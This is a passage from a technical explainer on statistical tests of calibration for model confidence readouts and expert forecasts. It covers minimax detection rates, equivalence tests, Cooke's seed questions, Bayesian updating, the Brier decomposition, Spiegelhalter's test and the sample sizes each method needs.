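All of this assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly. Lee and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. If the gap can be any continuous function of confidence, then for any test and any number of questions, there is a readout with an ECE of at least 0.1 that the test flags hardly more often than it flags a calibrated one.

An example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose we divide the range of confidence into a million tiny intervals and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the readout is ten points too high or too low there. (Near 0 and 1 the gap has to be smaller.) We then draw 100 questions with evenly spread confidences. The chance that any two fall in the same interval is about half a percent. If they all fall in different intervals, an answer with confidence p is right with probability p + 0.1 or p − 0.1, with even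 odds, which averages to p. The outcomes then have exactly the same distribution as those of a calibrated readout, so no analysis can tell the two apart. With more questions, shared intervals would become common, but we can always make the intervals smaller.

This result matters only for readouts whose confidences vary continuously, such as probes and token probabilities. If a model states only round numbers like 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, many answers share each value, and an ordinary binomial test at each value works without assuming smoothness. Lee and colleagues use such tests for readouts with a finite set of outputs.

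With smoothness s and K classes, the smallest ECE that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1)).

This rate is minimax, meaning it is the best that any test can guarantee against the worst-case miscalibration of that smoothness. T-Cal attains it when s is known, and its adaptive version comes within a logarithmic factor. When answers are scored as right or wrong, K is 2, so for Lipschitz curves the detectable error shrinks as n^(−2/5). Halving that error takes 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as many questions.

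| Assumption about the fault | Detectable error shrinks as | Questions to halve it | Questions to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shape | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| s = 2 | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times | 178 times |
| s = 1 (Lipschitz) | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| s = 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |

These rates describe how the required number of questions grows as the miscalibration gets smaller, but they don't give the number itself. If 300 questions were enough to detect an ECE of 0.10, detecting an ECE of 0.05 would take about 1,700 under the Lipschitz assumption, compared with 1,200 for a fault of known shape. T-Cal's detection guarantee also assumes that the confidences cover the whole range fairly evenly, which is doubtful for a readout that mostly gives values above 0.9.

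Testing the full set of probabilities over many possible answers is far harder. With ten possible answers and s = 1, halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as much data.

Lee and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 data points. The confidences were spread evenly, and the true frequencies oscillated above and below them. T-Cal missed this miscalibration less often than a test of slope and intercept or an ECE test with a fixed number of bins. More data did not improve the other two tests, because the oscillations cancelled out along the fitted line or inside the bins. The comparison favored T-Cal, because it is designed to find this kind of miscalibration and the researchers set its number of bins using the known smoothness of the curve. For a readout that is simply overconfident, a test of slope and intercept would be the better choice. Even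 the smallest simulation had far more data than a tester with a few dozen resolved questions.

The raw expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to tell whether an image classifier is miscalibrated. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the T-Cal test rejected the hypothesis of calibration for one recalibrated network with an ECE of 0.62%, but accepted it for another, recalibrated by the same method, with an ECE of 1.13%.

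### Measures that ignore fine oscillations

The readout with a million intervals, whose miscalibration is undetectable, has an ECE near 0.1 but would do little harm to anyone relying on it. Suppose that answers stated at 0.801 are right 70.1% of the time and equally many answers stated at 0.802 are right 90.2% of the time. Replacing both numbers with 0.8015 makes the readout calibrated. Someone who accepts every answer above 0.75 would accept the same answers either way.

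*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures miscalibration by the lower distance to calibration. This is the smallest average amount by which the stated probabilities would have to move to give a calibrated readout. In the example it is at most 0.0005. For a readout that gives 0.80 to every answer when 70% are right, the distance is 0.10, the same as the ECE.

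ECE can also jump when confidences barely change. A readout that gives 0.5 to every answer when half are right has an ECE of zero. If it gave 0.501 to the right answers and 0.499 to the wrong ones, its ECE would be 0.499, although each confidence moved by only 0.001. The distance to calibration would be at most 0.001.

In practice the tester can compute a related quantity, the smooth calibration error, which always lies within a constant factor of the distance. It is the largest value of

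|average of (y − p) · w(p)|

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than p itself. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the pooled comparison of stated probabilities with right answers. A weight that rises with p picks up a readout that is too extreme. Because w has to change gradually, oscillations within a narrow range of confidence nearly cancel.

Hu and colleagues show that a test based on this measure can distinguish a calibrated readout from one at distance ε using a number of questions proportional to 1/ε². Halving the detectable error takes 4 times the data, as it does for a fault of known shape. No test can improve on this rate, because distinguishing a fair coin from one with a bias of ε already takes that many tosses. For several binned and smoothed versions of ECE, they prove that a test needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 questions, so halving the detectable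 error takes 5.7 times the data.

The advantage comes from solving an easier problem, which is the relevant one for most decisions about relying on a readout. However, the result leaves out the constant in front of 1/ε² and requires the test to be right only two times out of three, so it does not show that 30 or 100 questions are enough for any particular gap.

The cumulative tests described by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also do without bins. The tester sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of the differences:

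C_k = (1/n) · Σ (y_j − p_j), summed over the k answers with the lowest confidence.

When this total is plotted against k/n, the curve slopes upward where the readout is underconfident and downward where it is overconfident, and its slope equals the average gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the curve's largest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is the difference between its highest and lowest points. For a calibrated readout and a large sample, these statistics average 1.25 and 1.60 times the standard deviation of the final total, respectively. That standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the noise floor falls as the sample grows.

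If a readout is too high or too low everywhere, the generality of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds at most about a fifth to the number of questions needed. Its 5% limit is 2.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for the pooled comparison. The increase is much larger if the readout is too extreme. When confidences are evenly spread and ten points too close to 0 or 1, the running total climbs to only 0.05 at the midpoint and then falls back to zero. Detecting that takes roughly 500 questions, compared with about 140 for a test designed for this kind of miscalibration.

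Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the cumulative statistics can distinguish any miscalibrated readout from a calibrated one, given enough questions. The number needed depends on the fault and grows without limit as the oscillations get finer, so no fixed number of questions is enough to detect every fault with an ECE of 0.1. The proof is therefore compatible with the impossibility result of Lee and colleagues.

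### The conclave example

Paleka and colleagues use the conclave example to argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. The forecast that gave each of five front-runners a 10% chance looks badly calibrated when one of them wins, although one of them would win half the time if those probabilities were right.

One success in five would be an ordinary result even if more than one man could win. With five independent events at 10% each, at least one would happen 41% of the time and at least two 8% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, a tester could reject the forecast only after three or more successes.

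If the other 95 cardinals share the remaining 50% equally and these are the true chances, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE is 0.01 whoever becomes Pope. If a front-runner wins, the forecast in the top bin is ten points too low, and the top and bottom bins each contribute 0.005 to the ECE. If an outsider wins, the forecast in the top bin is ten points too high, and the contributions are the same. The ECE is entirely noise, because neither bin can match its stated probabilities in a single conclave. The correction in T-Cal would remove the apparent fault when a front-runner wins, since the products of differences in the top bin then add up to a negative number.

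The example therefore does not show that a useful forecast is worse calibrated, but the complaint is partly right. Calibration does not measure discrimination, as the forecast of 1% for every cardinal showed. Also, on a small sample, *measured* calibration error penalises informative readouts, because the noise floor rises when the confidences spread over more bins.

On 100 independent questions, half of which the model answers correctly on average, two perfectly calibrated readouts can have different average ECEs. A readout that always gives 0.5 puts every answer in one bin and has an average ECE of 0.04. A readout whose confidences spread evenly over ten bins has an average ECE of 0.10. Only the second separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83, but someone who picked the readout with the lower ECE would choose the first more than nine times out of ten.

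Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score and the logarithmic score together with calibration, which would expose the constant readout. Any ECE reported with them should include the noise floor for its readout, because the noise floors of two readouts can differ by more than the miscalibration a tester is trying to detect.

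## Showing that a readout is calibrated enough to rely on

The tests described so far look for evidence against calibration. Someone who wants to use a readout needs evidence in its favour, and it is tempting to treat a passed test as that evidence. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A tester tried the readout on 40 resolved questions, and the test did not reject calibration.
2. If the readout had a large calibration gap, the test would have rejected it.
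3. Therefore the readout has no large calibration gap.
4. People can rely on the confidence of a readout that has no large calibration gap.
5. Therefore people can rely on this readout's confidence.

The argument fails because 40 questions are too few to reliably detect a large gap, such as when a readout gives 0.80 to every answer but only 70% are right. A tester who looks only for overconfidence has to flag a readout when 27 or fewer of the 40 answers are right, which happens to a calibrated readout 4.3% of the time. The test misses the overconfident readout 58% of the time, so its power is 42%. If the tester splits the allowed false alarms between overconfidence and underconfidence, the power falls to 30%.

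| Truly right, when the readout gives 0.80 | Chance of passing the one-sided test on 40 questions |
|---|---|
| 80% | 96% |
| 75% | 82% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 60% | 13% |

A pass is fairly good evidence against a gap of 20 points but weak evidence against a gap of five or ten. A readout that states 80% confidence can get 28 of 40 questions right, a ten-point gap, and still pass. If "calibrated" and "overconfident by ten points" start out equally likely, a pass on 40 questions raises the probability of "calibrated" to 62%, compared with 56% for a pass on 20.

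The claim that people can rely on a readout with no large gap also needs a limit on how large the gap can be. That limit depends on what they use the readout for.

### Equivalence tests

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell whether there is no important difference or the sample is too small to reveal one. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the calibration gap is at least as large as a stated margin, and the data have to rule that out. The usual calibration tests, including the one Delong and Wüthrich propose in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration of Mean Estimates* (2025), start from the assumption that there is no gap.

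The margin, like the gap in a power calculation, should be the smallest one that matters in practice, which FORRT's *Equivalence Testing* calls the "smallest effect size of interest". Suppose that using a right answer saves a researcher three days of work and using a wrong one wastes seven. Using the answers then saves time overall only if more than 70% of them are right, so for answers stated at 0.80 the margin for overconfidence is ten percentage points. The tester also has to fix the margin in advance, because it is always possible to find one that the data just satisfy.

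The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. For a stated probability p and a margin δ, the null hypothesis of the first test is that the true frequency is p − δ or lower, and that of the second is that it is p + δ or higher. The tester concludes that the readout is calibrated within the margin only if both hypotheses are rejected. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because the true frequency cannot be too low and too high at once.

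For this to happen, the share of right answers must lie at least 1.645 standard deviations inside each end of the margin. If the readout is exactly calibrated, the share varies around p and can miss on either side. To succeed 80% of the time, the tester can allow a 10% chance of missing on each side, which puts each limit 1.28 standard deviations from p. The margin therefore has to span 1.645 + 1.28 standard deviations:

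δ = (1.645 + 1.28) · √(p(1 − p)/n), so n = 8.56 · p(1 − p)/δ².

At p = 0.80, this gives 137 questions for a margin of ten points and 548 for a margin of five. The ordinary two-sided test happens to need 137 questions as well to detect a ten-point gap.

These counts assume a perfectly calibrated readout, which is rare. A readout that gives 80% when the true frequency is 75% is overconfident by five points, which is acceptable under a ten-point margin. But 75% is only five points above the limit of 70%, so showing that the true frequency is above the limit takes about 500 questions.

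| Margin, at a stated confidence of 0.80 | Questions if exactly calibrated | Questions if overconfident by half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 61 | 240 |
| 10 points | 137 | 500 |
| 5 points | 548 | 1,810 |

With 40 questions, no score can establish calibration within ten points, because ruling out a true frequency of 70% requires at least 34 right answers and ruling out 90% requires at most 32. A tester who doesn't mind underconfidence can drop the upper limit, which reduces the number of questions required for a perfectly calibrated readout from 137 to about 119. Passing this test is possible with 40 questions, but a calibrated readout gets at least 34 right only 29% of the time.

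The same reasoning applies to the slope in logistic recalibration. If half the stated confidences are 0.8 and half are 0.2, it takes about 310 questions to show that the slope is within 0.3 of its ideal value of 1, even when the true slope is exactly 1.

### Calibration questions for human experts

Analysts who rely on human experts face the same shortage of questions. When they cannot measure a quantity, they may ask experts for a range and the probability that it contains the true value. They add calibration questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and count how often the experts' ranges contain the true value.

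Analysts often just compare this hit rate with the stated confidence. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) show in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that if a test passes experts only when the two numbers match exactly, adding questions makes it harder for a well-calibrated expert to pass. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time scores exactly 9 out of 10 in 39% of tests, but exactly 90 out of 100 in only 13%.

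They propose an equivalence test with a margin of five points and simulate it 100,000 times for each of ten sample sizes, from 10 ranges to 250. They recommend it above about 50 ranges, although in their own comparison it has more power than the exact match only from 80. Even then, the test is hard to pass. With 100 ranges stated at 90%, only a score of 91 passes outright, while scores of 90 and 92 pass or fail by a random draw. With 250 ranges, scores from 223 to 231 pass outright, which a perfectly calibrated expert achieves about 62% of the time. By the formula above, 80% power requires about 308 ranges.

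Dharmarathne and colleagues consider 10 to 30 calibration questions realistic, since each one adds to the experts' workload, and they conclude that formal testing may be impractical. They also applied the equivalence test to a Japanese study of geological disposal, in which 21 experts answered 16 calibration questions. For one of the two experts with the highest hit rates, 14 of the 16 stated 90% ranges contained the true value. The test settles a borderline score like this by a random draw, which went against the expert, and Dharmarathne and colleagues call the expert "not well-calibrated". That wording repeats the original mistake in reverse, because it treats a failure to show calibration as evidence of miscalibration. Almost no expert could be shown to be calibrated on only 16 questions.

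Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a widely used method for combining expert opinions, weights experts by their answers to a small set of calibration questions, which Cooke calls seed questions. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If the expert is calibrated, the true values fall into the four intervals these percentiles define with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the p-value of a test of this hypothesis. To set the expert's weight, the method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose score is below a cutoff get no weight.

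Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, argue for at least 15. They note that with ten questions even the best possible expert scores only 0.83, because ten true values cannot be split in the expected proportions. They also warn against reading much into differences between scores. They report a common rule that treats any score above 0.05 as good calibration, which again takes a failure to reject calibration as evidence for it.

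Small sets of questions are more useful for finding poorly calibrated experts. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. Ten questions can be enough to identify such an expert. With ten 90% ranges, a tester can reject anyone whose ranges contain the truth six times or fewer. By a binomial calculation, this rule has an 83% chance of rejecting an expert whose ranges contain the truth half the time, but only a 12% chance of rejecting one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time.

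Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions seems to improve the combined forecasts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with 7 to 17 seed questions each. They computed the weights from 80% of the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting scored better overall than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. However, the score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and the gain came from informativeness. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse. The result supports using a dozen questions to decide which experts to weight more heavily, but it does not show that those experts' probabilities are right.

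Seed questions about continuous quantities provide more information than questions with right-or-wrong outcomes. Hanea and Nane note that scoring experts on the probabilities they give for discrete events takes many more seed questions. A confidence readout gives this kind of probability.

### Confidence bands for the whole curve

An equivalence test at 0.80 does not show that the readout is accurate at 0.95. To cover every confidence level at once, a tester needs a band that contains the whole calibration curve with 95% confidence. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) construct such a band in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, assuming only that the true frequency of right answers never falls as the stated confidence rises.

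The tester sorts the answers by confidence and considers every block of neighbouring answers. The number of right answers in a block gives exact binomial upper and lower bounds. Because the calibration curve never falls, the upper bound at the bottom of a block also holds for all lower confidences, and the lower bound at the top holds for all higher ones. The tightest bounds at each confidence level form a band. If the band lies entirely within δ of the line where frequency equals confidence, the tester can conclude that the readout is calibrated within δ at every level.

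The guarantee requires a lot of data. If 100 answers all have different confidences, the method computes 10,100 bounds and divides the 5% error rate equally among them. If 16 of the 20 answers in a block are right, the bounds then show only that the frequency of correct answers is above about 30% at the block's highest confidence and below about 99% at its lowest. Dimitriadis and colleagues say usefully narrow bands need at least 5,000 observations.

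With very large samples, an ordinary test can reject a model that the band shows is good enough to use. Dimitriadis and colleagues took three models that predict low birth weight and tested them on a million births that had not been used to fit them. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three with p-values near zero. For one of them, however, the band contained the line of perfect calibration everywhere, and it showed that a forecast of 5% corresponds to a true rate between 4.6% and 6.7%. Someone who can tolerate an error of two points at that level can rely on the forecast despite the rejection.

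### Answers given with near certainty

A ten-point margin is too wide for answers stated at 0.99 confidence, because it would accept an error rate of 11% when the stated confidence implies 1%. For very high confidence, it is better to set a ceiling on the share of wrong answers.

If the true error rate is ε, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A run without errors rules out an error rate of ε or more, at 95% confidence, once this chance falls to 5%:

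n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

If every answer is right, it takes 59 questions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. For a ceiling of ε, the number needed is about 3/ε. After 40 right answers out of 40, the error rate could still be as high as 7.2% at the same confidence level.

| Error rate to rule out | Questions with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
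|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The counts in the column for no errors are minimums, and a good readout can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A readout with a true error rate of 1% gets through 59 questions without a mistake only 55% of the time. If the tester plans for 124 questions and allows two errors, the same readout passes 87% of the time, and the test protects equally well against an error rate of 5%.

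The ceiling must also be well above the readout's stated error rate. If answers stated at 0.99 are wrong exactly 1% of the time, the chance of 299 right answers in a row is only 5%, so a perfectly calibrated readout would nearly always fail this test for an error rate below 1%. The same test is sensible for answers stated at 0.999, which would pass 74% of the time if calibrated.

### Estimating the gap instead of testing it

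All of these methods give a result of either "shown" or "not shown", and with few resolved questions it is nearly always "not shown". A Bayesian analysis instead gives a probability distribution over the possible sizes of the gap. The tester starts with a prior distribution, which describes what they believe before seeing the outcomes, and updates it with each resolved question. From the updated distribution, called the posterior, the tester can calculate how likely it is that the gap is small enough, which is what people usually want to know.

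The best argument for this approach is that some decisions have to be made before 137 questions resolve. In the example where a right answer saves three days and a wrong one loses seven, using an answer saves 10q − 7 days on average, where q is the probability that it is right. Someone who has to decide now needs only their best estimate of q. If it is above 0.70, using the answers is the better choice, even if the evidence would not pass any test.

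The beta distribution makes the updating easy. If the prior for the true frequency at 0.80 is Beta(a, b), then after k right answers out of n the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its average is (a + k)/(a + b + n). The prior acts like a + b questions that the tester has already seen, a of them with right answers. Suppose a trusting tester starts with Beta(16, 4), which averages 0.80, and a sceptical one with Beta(14, 6), which averages 0.70. The table shows the probability each tester gives to the readout being overconfident by less than ten points.

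| Right answers | Trusting tester | Sceptical tester |
|---|---|---|
| No questions yet | 87% | 53% |
| 8 of 10 | 91% | 68% |
| 32 of 40 | 96% | 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 99% | 98% |

With ten questions, the prior matters more than the data. The trusting tester was nearly convinced at the start and learned little, while the sceptic still thinks there is about a one in three chance that the gap is ten points or more. If the trusting tester had seen six right answers out of ten, both would have ended up with the same posterior, Beta(22, 8), despite seeing different results. The priors differ by the equivalent of two right answers, which would matter much less with a hundred questions.

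The ten questions still raise the sceptic's estimate of the true frequency from 0.70, where using the answers breaks even, to 0.733, where each answer used brings an expected gain of a third of a day. This is a good enough reason to start using answers if the user can stop later, but a poor one for a commitment that is hard to reverse.

After 40 questions with 32 right answers, the trusting tester is 96% sure that the overconfidence is below ten points, while the equivalence test for overconfidence still requires two more right answers. The extra assurance comes from the twenty questions built into the prior. Including them is justified if the tester has comparable results, for example from the same readout on similar questions. Without such results, the 96% partly reflects data that nobody collected, and the tester should at least report the sceptic's 89% next to it.

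## Using proper scoring rules to test and compare readouts

An estimate of the calibration gap helps someone who already has a readout, but someone choosing between several also needs to compare their discrimination. The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², combines calibration and discrimination in a single number, so it is useful for choosing a readout. However, a good score does not show that the readout is calibrated.

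### What the Brier score contains

Group the answers by stated probability, and suppose that group k holds n_k of the n answers, all stated at p_k, of which a share ȳ_k is right. The average of (p − y)² within the group is

(p_k − ȳ_k)² + ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k),

which is the squared calibration gap plus the variance of the outcomes. Averaging over all groups, with ȳ for the overall share of right answers, gives a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

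Brier score = ȳ(1 − ȳ) + Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − ȳ_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)².

- Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on how many answers are right and is the same for every readout of those answers.
- Calibration error, Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − ȳ_k)², raises the score and so makes it worse.
- Discrimination, Σ (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)², lowers the score. It is large when some groups have many more right answers than others.

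A readout with a large calibration error can still get a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one if it discriminates better. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right. A perfectly calibrated readout gives 0.6 for half of the answers and 0.4 for the rest. Its Brier score is 0.25 (uncertainty) + 0 (calibration error) − 0.01 (discrimination) = 0.24. Another readout gives 0.95 for half of the answers and 0.05 for the rest, but the true frequencies are 80% and 20%, so it is 15 points too extreme at both levels. Its score is 0.25 + 0.0225 − 0.09 = 0.1825, which is much better. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) warns that some researchers nevertheless equate the Brier score with calibration.

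*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the same pattern in real readouts. It compared three confidence signals on 842 test questions, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The probe had learned to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other, not whether an answer was correct.

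| Readout | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The readout with the best Brier score has the worst calibration. Stated confidence has a low calibration error because it stays close to 28%, the overall share of right answers.

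The difference between 0.0017 and 0.0022 means little, because the calibration term has a noise floor, just as ECE does. With confidences spread evenly over B groups, a perfectly calibrated readout's calibration term averages about B/(6n), which is 0.002 for ten groups and 842 questions. With 100 questions it is 0.017, more than the 0.01 that a true ten-point gap at every confidence level would add. The same noise raises the discrimination term by almost as much, so a small sample inflates both terms without changing the average Brier score.

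Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because uncertainty differs between the sets. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored Claude Opus on resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model's Brier score improved from 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on those that resolved after June 2025. Discrimination worsened from 0.048 to 0.034, but falls of 0.011 in calibration error and 0.018 in uncertainty outweighed this. The fall in uncertainty only means that the later outcomes were less evenly divided.

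### Spiegelhalter's test

The Brier score can still provide a calibration test, because a calibrated readout's stated probabilities imply what its score should be. An answer stated at p has an expected score of p(1 − p) if p is correct. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the difference between the actual and the expected score simplifies to

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

If the readout is calibrated, this difference averages zero and has variance (1 − 2p)²p(1 − p). Adding up the differences and dividing by their standard error gives the test that David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986:

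z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)).

If the readout is calibrated and the sample is large, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. If 27 of 40 answers stated at 0.80 are right, the numerator is (27 − 32) × (−0.6) = 3, the standard error is 1.52, and z is 1.98. A positive value means the Brier score is worse than the readout's probabilities imply. The test does not require bins. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used formal calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction.

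The factor 1 − 2p determines which faults the test can find. It is zero at p = 0.5, so answers stated at 0.5 have no effect on z. Such an answer has a Brier score of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong, so its score contains no information about calibration. If a readout gives 0.5 to 60 of 100 answers, the test uses only the other 40.

The factor also changes sign at 0.5, which can hide a uniform bias. Suppose a readout gives 0.8 to half of the answers and 0.2 to the rest, but the true frequencies are 70% and 10%, so it is ten points too high at both levels. On average, answers given 0.8 score 0.06 worse than expected and answers given 0.2 score 0.06 better, so z averages zero however many questions resolve. The pooled comparison of stated probabilities with right answers detects this bias with about 120 questions.

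If the readout is too extreme instead, Spiegelhalter's test is the more powerful of the two. In the earlier example, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 and a slope of 0.7, the pooled comparison does not detect the error, while Spiegelhalter's test has 80% power with about 240 questions. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), which classifies 21 machine-learning methods partly by Spiegelhalter's statistic, states that the statistic mainly tests whether the average stated probability matches the overall share of successes. This is roughly true when all confidences lie on the same side of 0.5 but wrong when they are symmetric around 0.5.

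*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls Spiegelhalter's test less powerful than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, citing experiments in which researchers deliberately miscalibrated a calibrated classifier. This ranking can't hold for every kind of miscalibration. When a readout is too extreme, Spiegelhalter's test is close to the most powerful test possible, and a test with ten bins needs about twice as many questions to match it.

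The normal approximation also fails when samples are small and confidences are extreme. Suppose a calibrated readout states 0.99 for each of 20 answers. A single wrong answer gives a z of 1.80, beyond the one-sided 5% limit of 1.64, so the test will reject the readout whenever at least one answer is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. Two wrong answers give a z of 4.0, which looks like overwhelming evidence of miscalibration, but two or more answers will be wrong in 1.7% of tests. The tester can keep the false alarm rate to 5% or less by taking the limit from simulated outcomes, as with ECE.

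*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied the test to sets of research questions this small. Each forecast was the probability that a repeated experiment would again find a statistically significant result. For 21 social science experiments, four forecasting methods had z values from 3.4 to 7.2. The values were this large despite the few questions because the forecasts were badly overconfident. The worst method had a Brier score of 0.346, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 every time. For 18 economics experiments, one method had a z of 0.8, which is no sign of miscalibration but also very weak evidence of calibration.

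### The most powerful test for a specified fault

The logarithmic score leads to a better test if the tester can state in advance what the fault would look like. Suppose the tester suspects that the correct probability for an answer stated at p is r. For example, r could be 0.70 whenever the readout states 0.80. The difference in total logarithmic score between the corrected version and the readout is

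Λ = Σ [y ln(r/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

If the questions are independent, the probability of the observed outcomes under the corrected version is the product of r over the right answers and 1 − r over the wrong ones. The readout's own probabilities give the same product with p in place of r. Λ is the log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of these two products.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no test with the same false alarm rate has more power against the specified alternative than one that rejects when the likelihood ratio is large. The tester chooses which outcomes lead to rejection. Their total probability under calibration can be at most 5%, and the tester wants their total probability under the fault to be as high as possible. The tester does best by adding outcomes in order of likelihood ratio (probability under the fault divided by probability under calibration),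 starting with the highest. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) uses the lemma to show why tests based on differences in logarithmic score do well when comparing two forecasts. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the lemma applies only if the test's false alarm rate is exactly the stated one. A rejection limit taken from simulated outcomes meets this condition closely.

If every answer has the same stated probability, Λ depends only on the number of right answers. The binomial test used for answers stated at 0.80 is therefore already the most powerful one, and the logarithmic score cannot reduce its 109 questions. With mixed confidences, Λ also determines how much each question should count. Apart from terms that do not depend on the outcomes, it equals

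Σ y · (logit(r) − logit(p)).

If the fault shifts all log-odds by the same amount, every question has equal weight, which gives the pooled comparison. If the log-odds are too extreme by a constant factor, the weight is proportional to logit(p). The table shows the size of the weights, scaled to 1 at a confidence of 0.80.

| Stated confidence | Pooled comparison | Spiegelhalter's test | Best test for a readout that is too extreme |
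|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.58 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.63 | 3.31 |

For a slight fault and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Spiegelhalter's test needs only about 3% more questions than the optimal test, because its weights are very close to the best ones. The optimal test's advantage can be small for other faults too. Suppose half of the answers are stated at 0.80 and are right 70% of the time, and half are stated at 0.95 and are right 90% of the time. A one-sided test based on Λ then needs about 126 questions for 80% power, and the pooled comparison needs about 130. A test based on the difference in Brier score needs about 152, because it weights each question by p − r, which gives too little weight to the answers stated at 0.95.

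The lemma's guarantee covers only the specified fault. For example, when confidences are symmetric around 0.5, the best test for a readout that is too extreme can miss one that is too high everywhere.

The tester also has to choose the correction before seeing the outcomes. A slope and intercept fitted to the same questions always give a logarithmic score at least as good as the original, even for a calibrated readout. When the readout is calibrated, twice the gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so twice the gain has to exceed 5.99 before the tester can reject calibration at the 5% level. Harrell's unreliability index, another test that *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* covers, works this way and has no power against purely curved faults.

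Another drawback of the logarithmic score is its sensitivity to extreme confidences. For example, a correction with a slope of 0.7 changes 0.99 to 0.961. One wrong answer stated at 0.99 then adds 1.35 to Λ, while a right answer subtracts only 0.029, so it takes about 46 right answers to offset one wrong one. At 0.999 it takes about 300. These weights are correct if the outcomes are recorded correctly, but they also mean that a single recording error can decide the test.

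A wrong answer stated with probability 1 gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Analysts usually prevent this by limiting the stated probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. The penalty for that answer is then 6.9 if the upper limit is 0.999 but 4.6 if it is 0.99, a difference that changes the average score on a 30-question test by 0.077. The penalty under the Brier score is never more than 1, which makes the Brier score less powerful for detecting faults at high confidence but safer when some outcomes may be recorded wrongly.

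### Comparing two readouts on the same questions

Suppose now that two readouts give probabilities b and p for the same answer, which is right with probability q. The advantage of the readout that states p is the amount by which its Brier score is lower:

d = (b − y)² − (p − y)² = b² − p² − 2y(b − p).

Only the last term depends on the outcome. Since y has variance q(1 − q),

Var(d) = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

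The average of d is (b − p)(b + p − 2q). This is zero when q is halfway between the two stated probabilities. Otherwise, the readout whose probability is closer to q has the better expected score.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive this variance for a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with the prices on Polymarket. To detect an average advantage of a given size, which they call the edge, with a one-sided test and 80% power, the number of questions must be at least

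n = 6.18 · 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge²,

where 6.18 is (1.64 + 0.84)², computed without rounding. They assume that q is 0.5, that the forecaster and the market differ by 15 points on a typical question, and that the questions are independent.

| Edge in Brier score | Resolved questions |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

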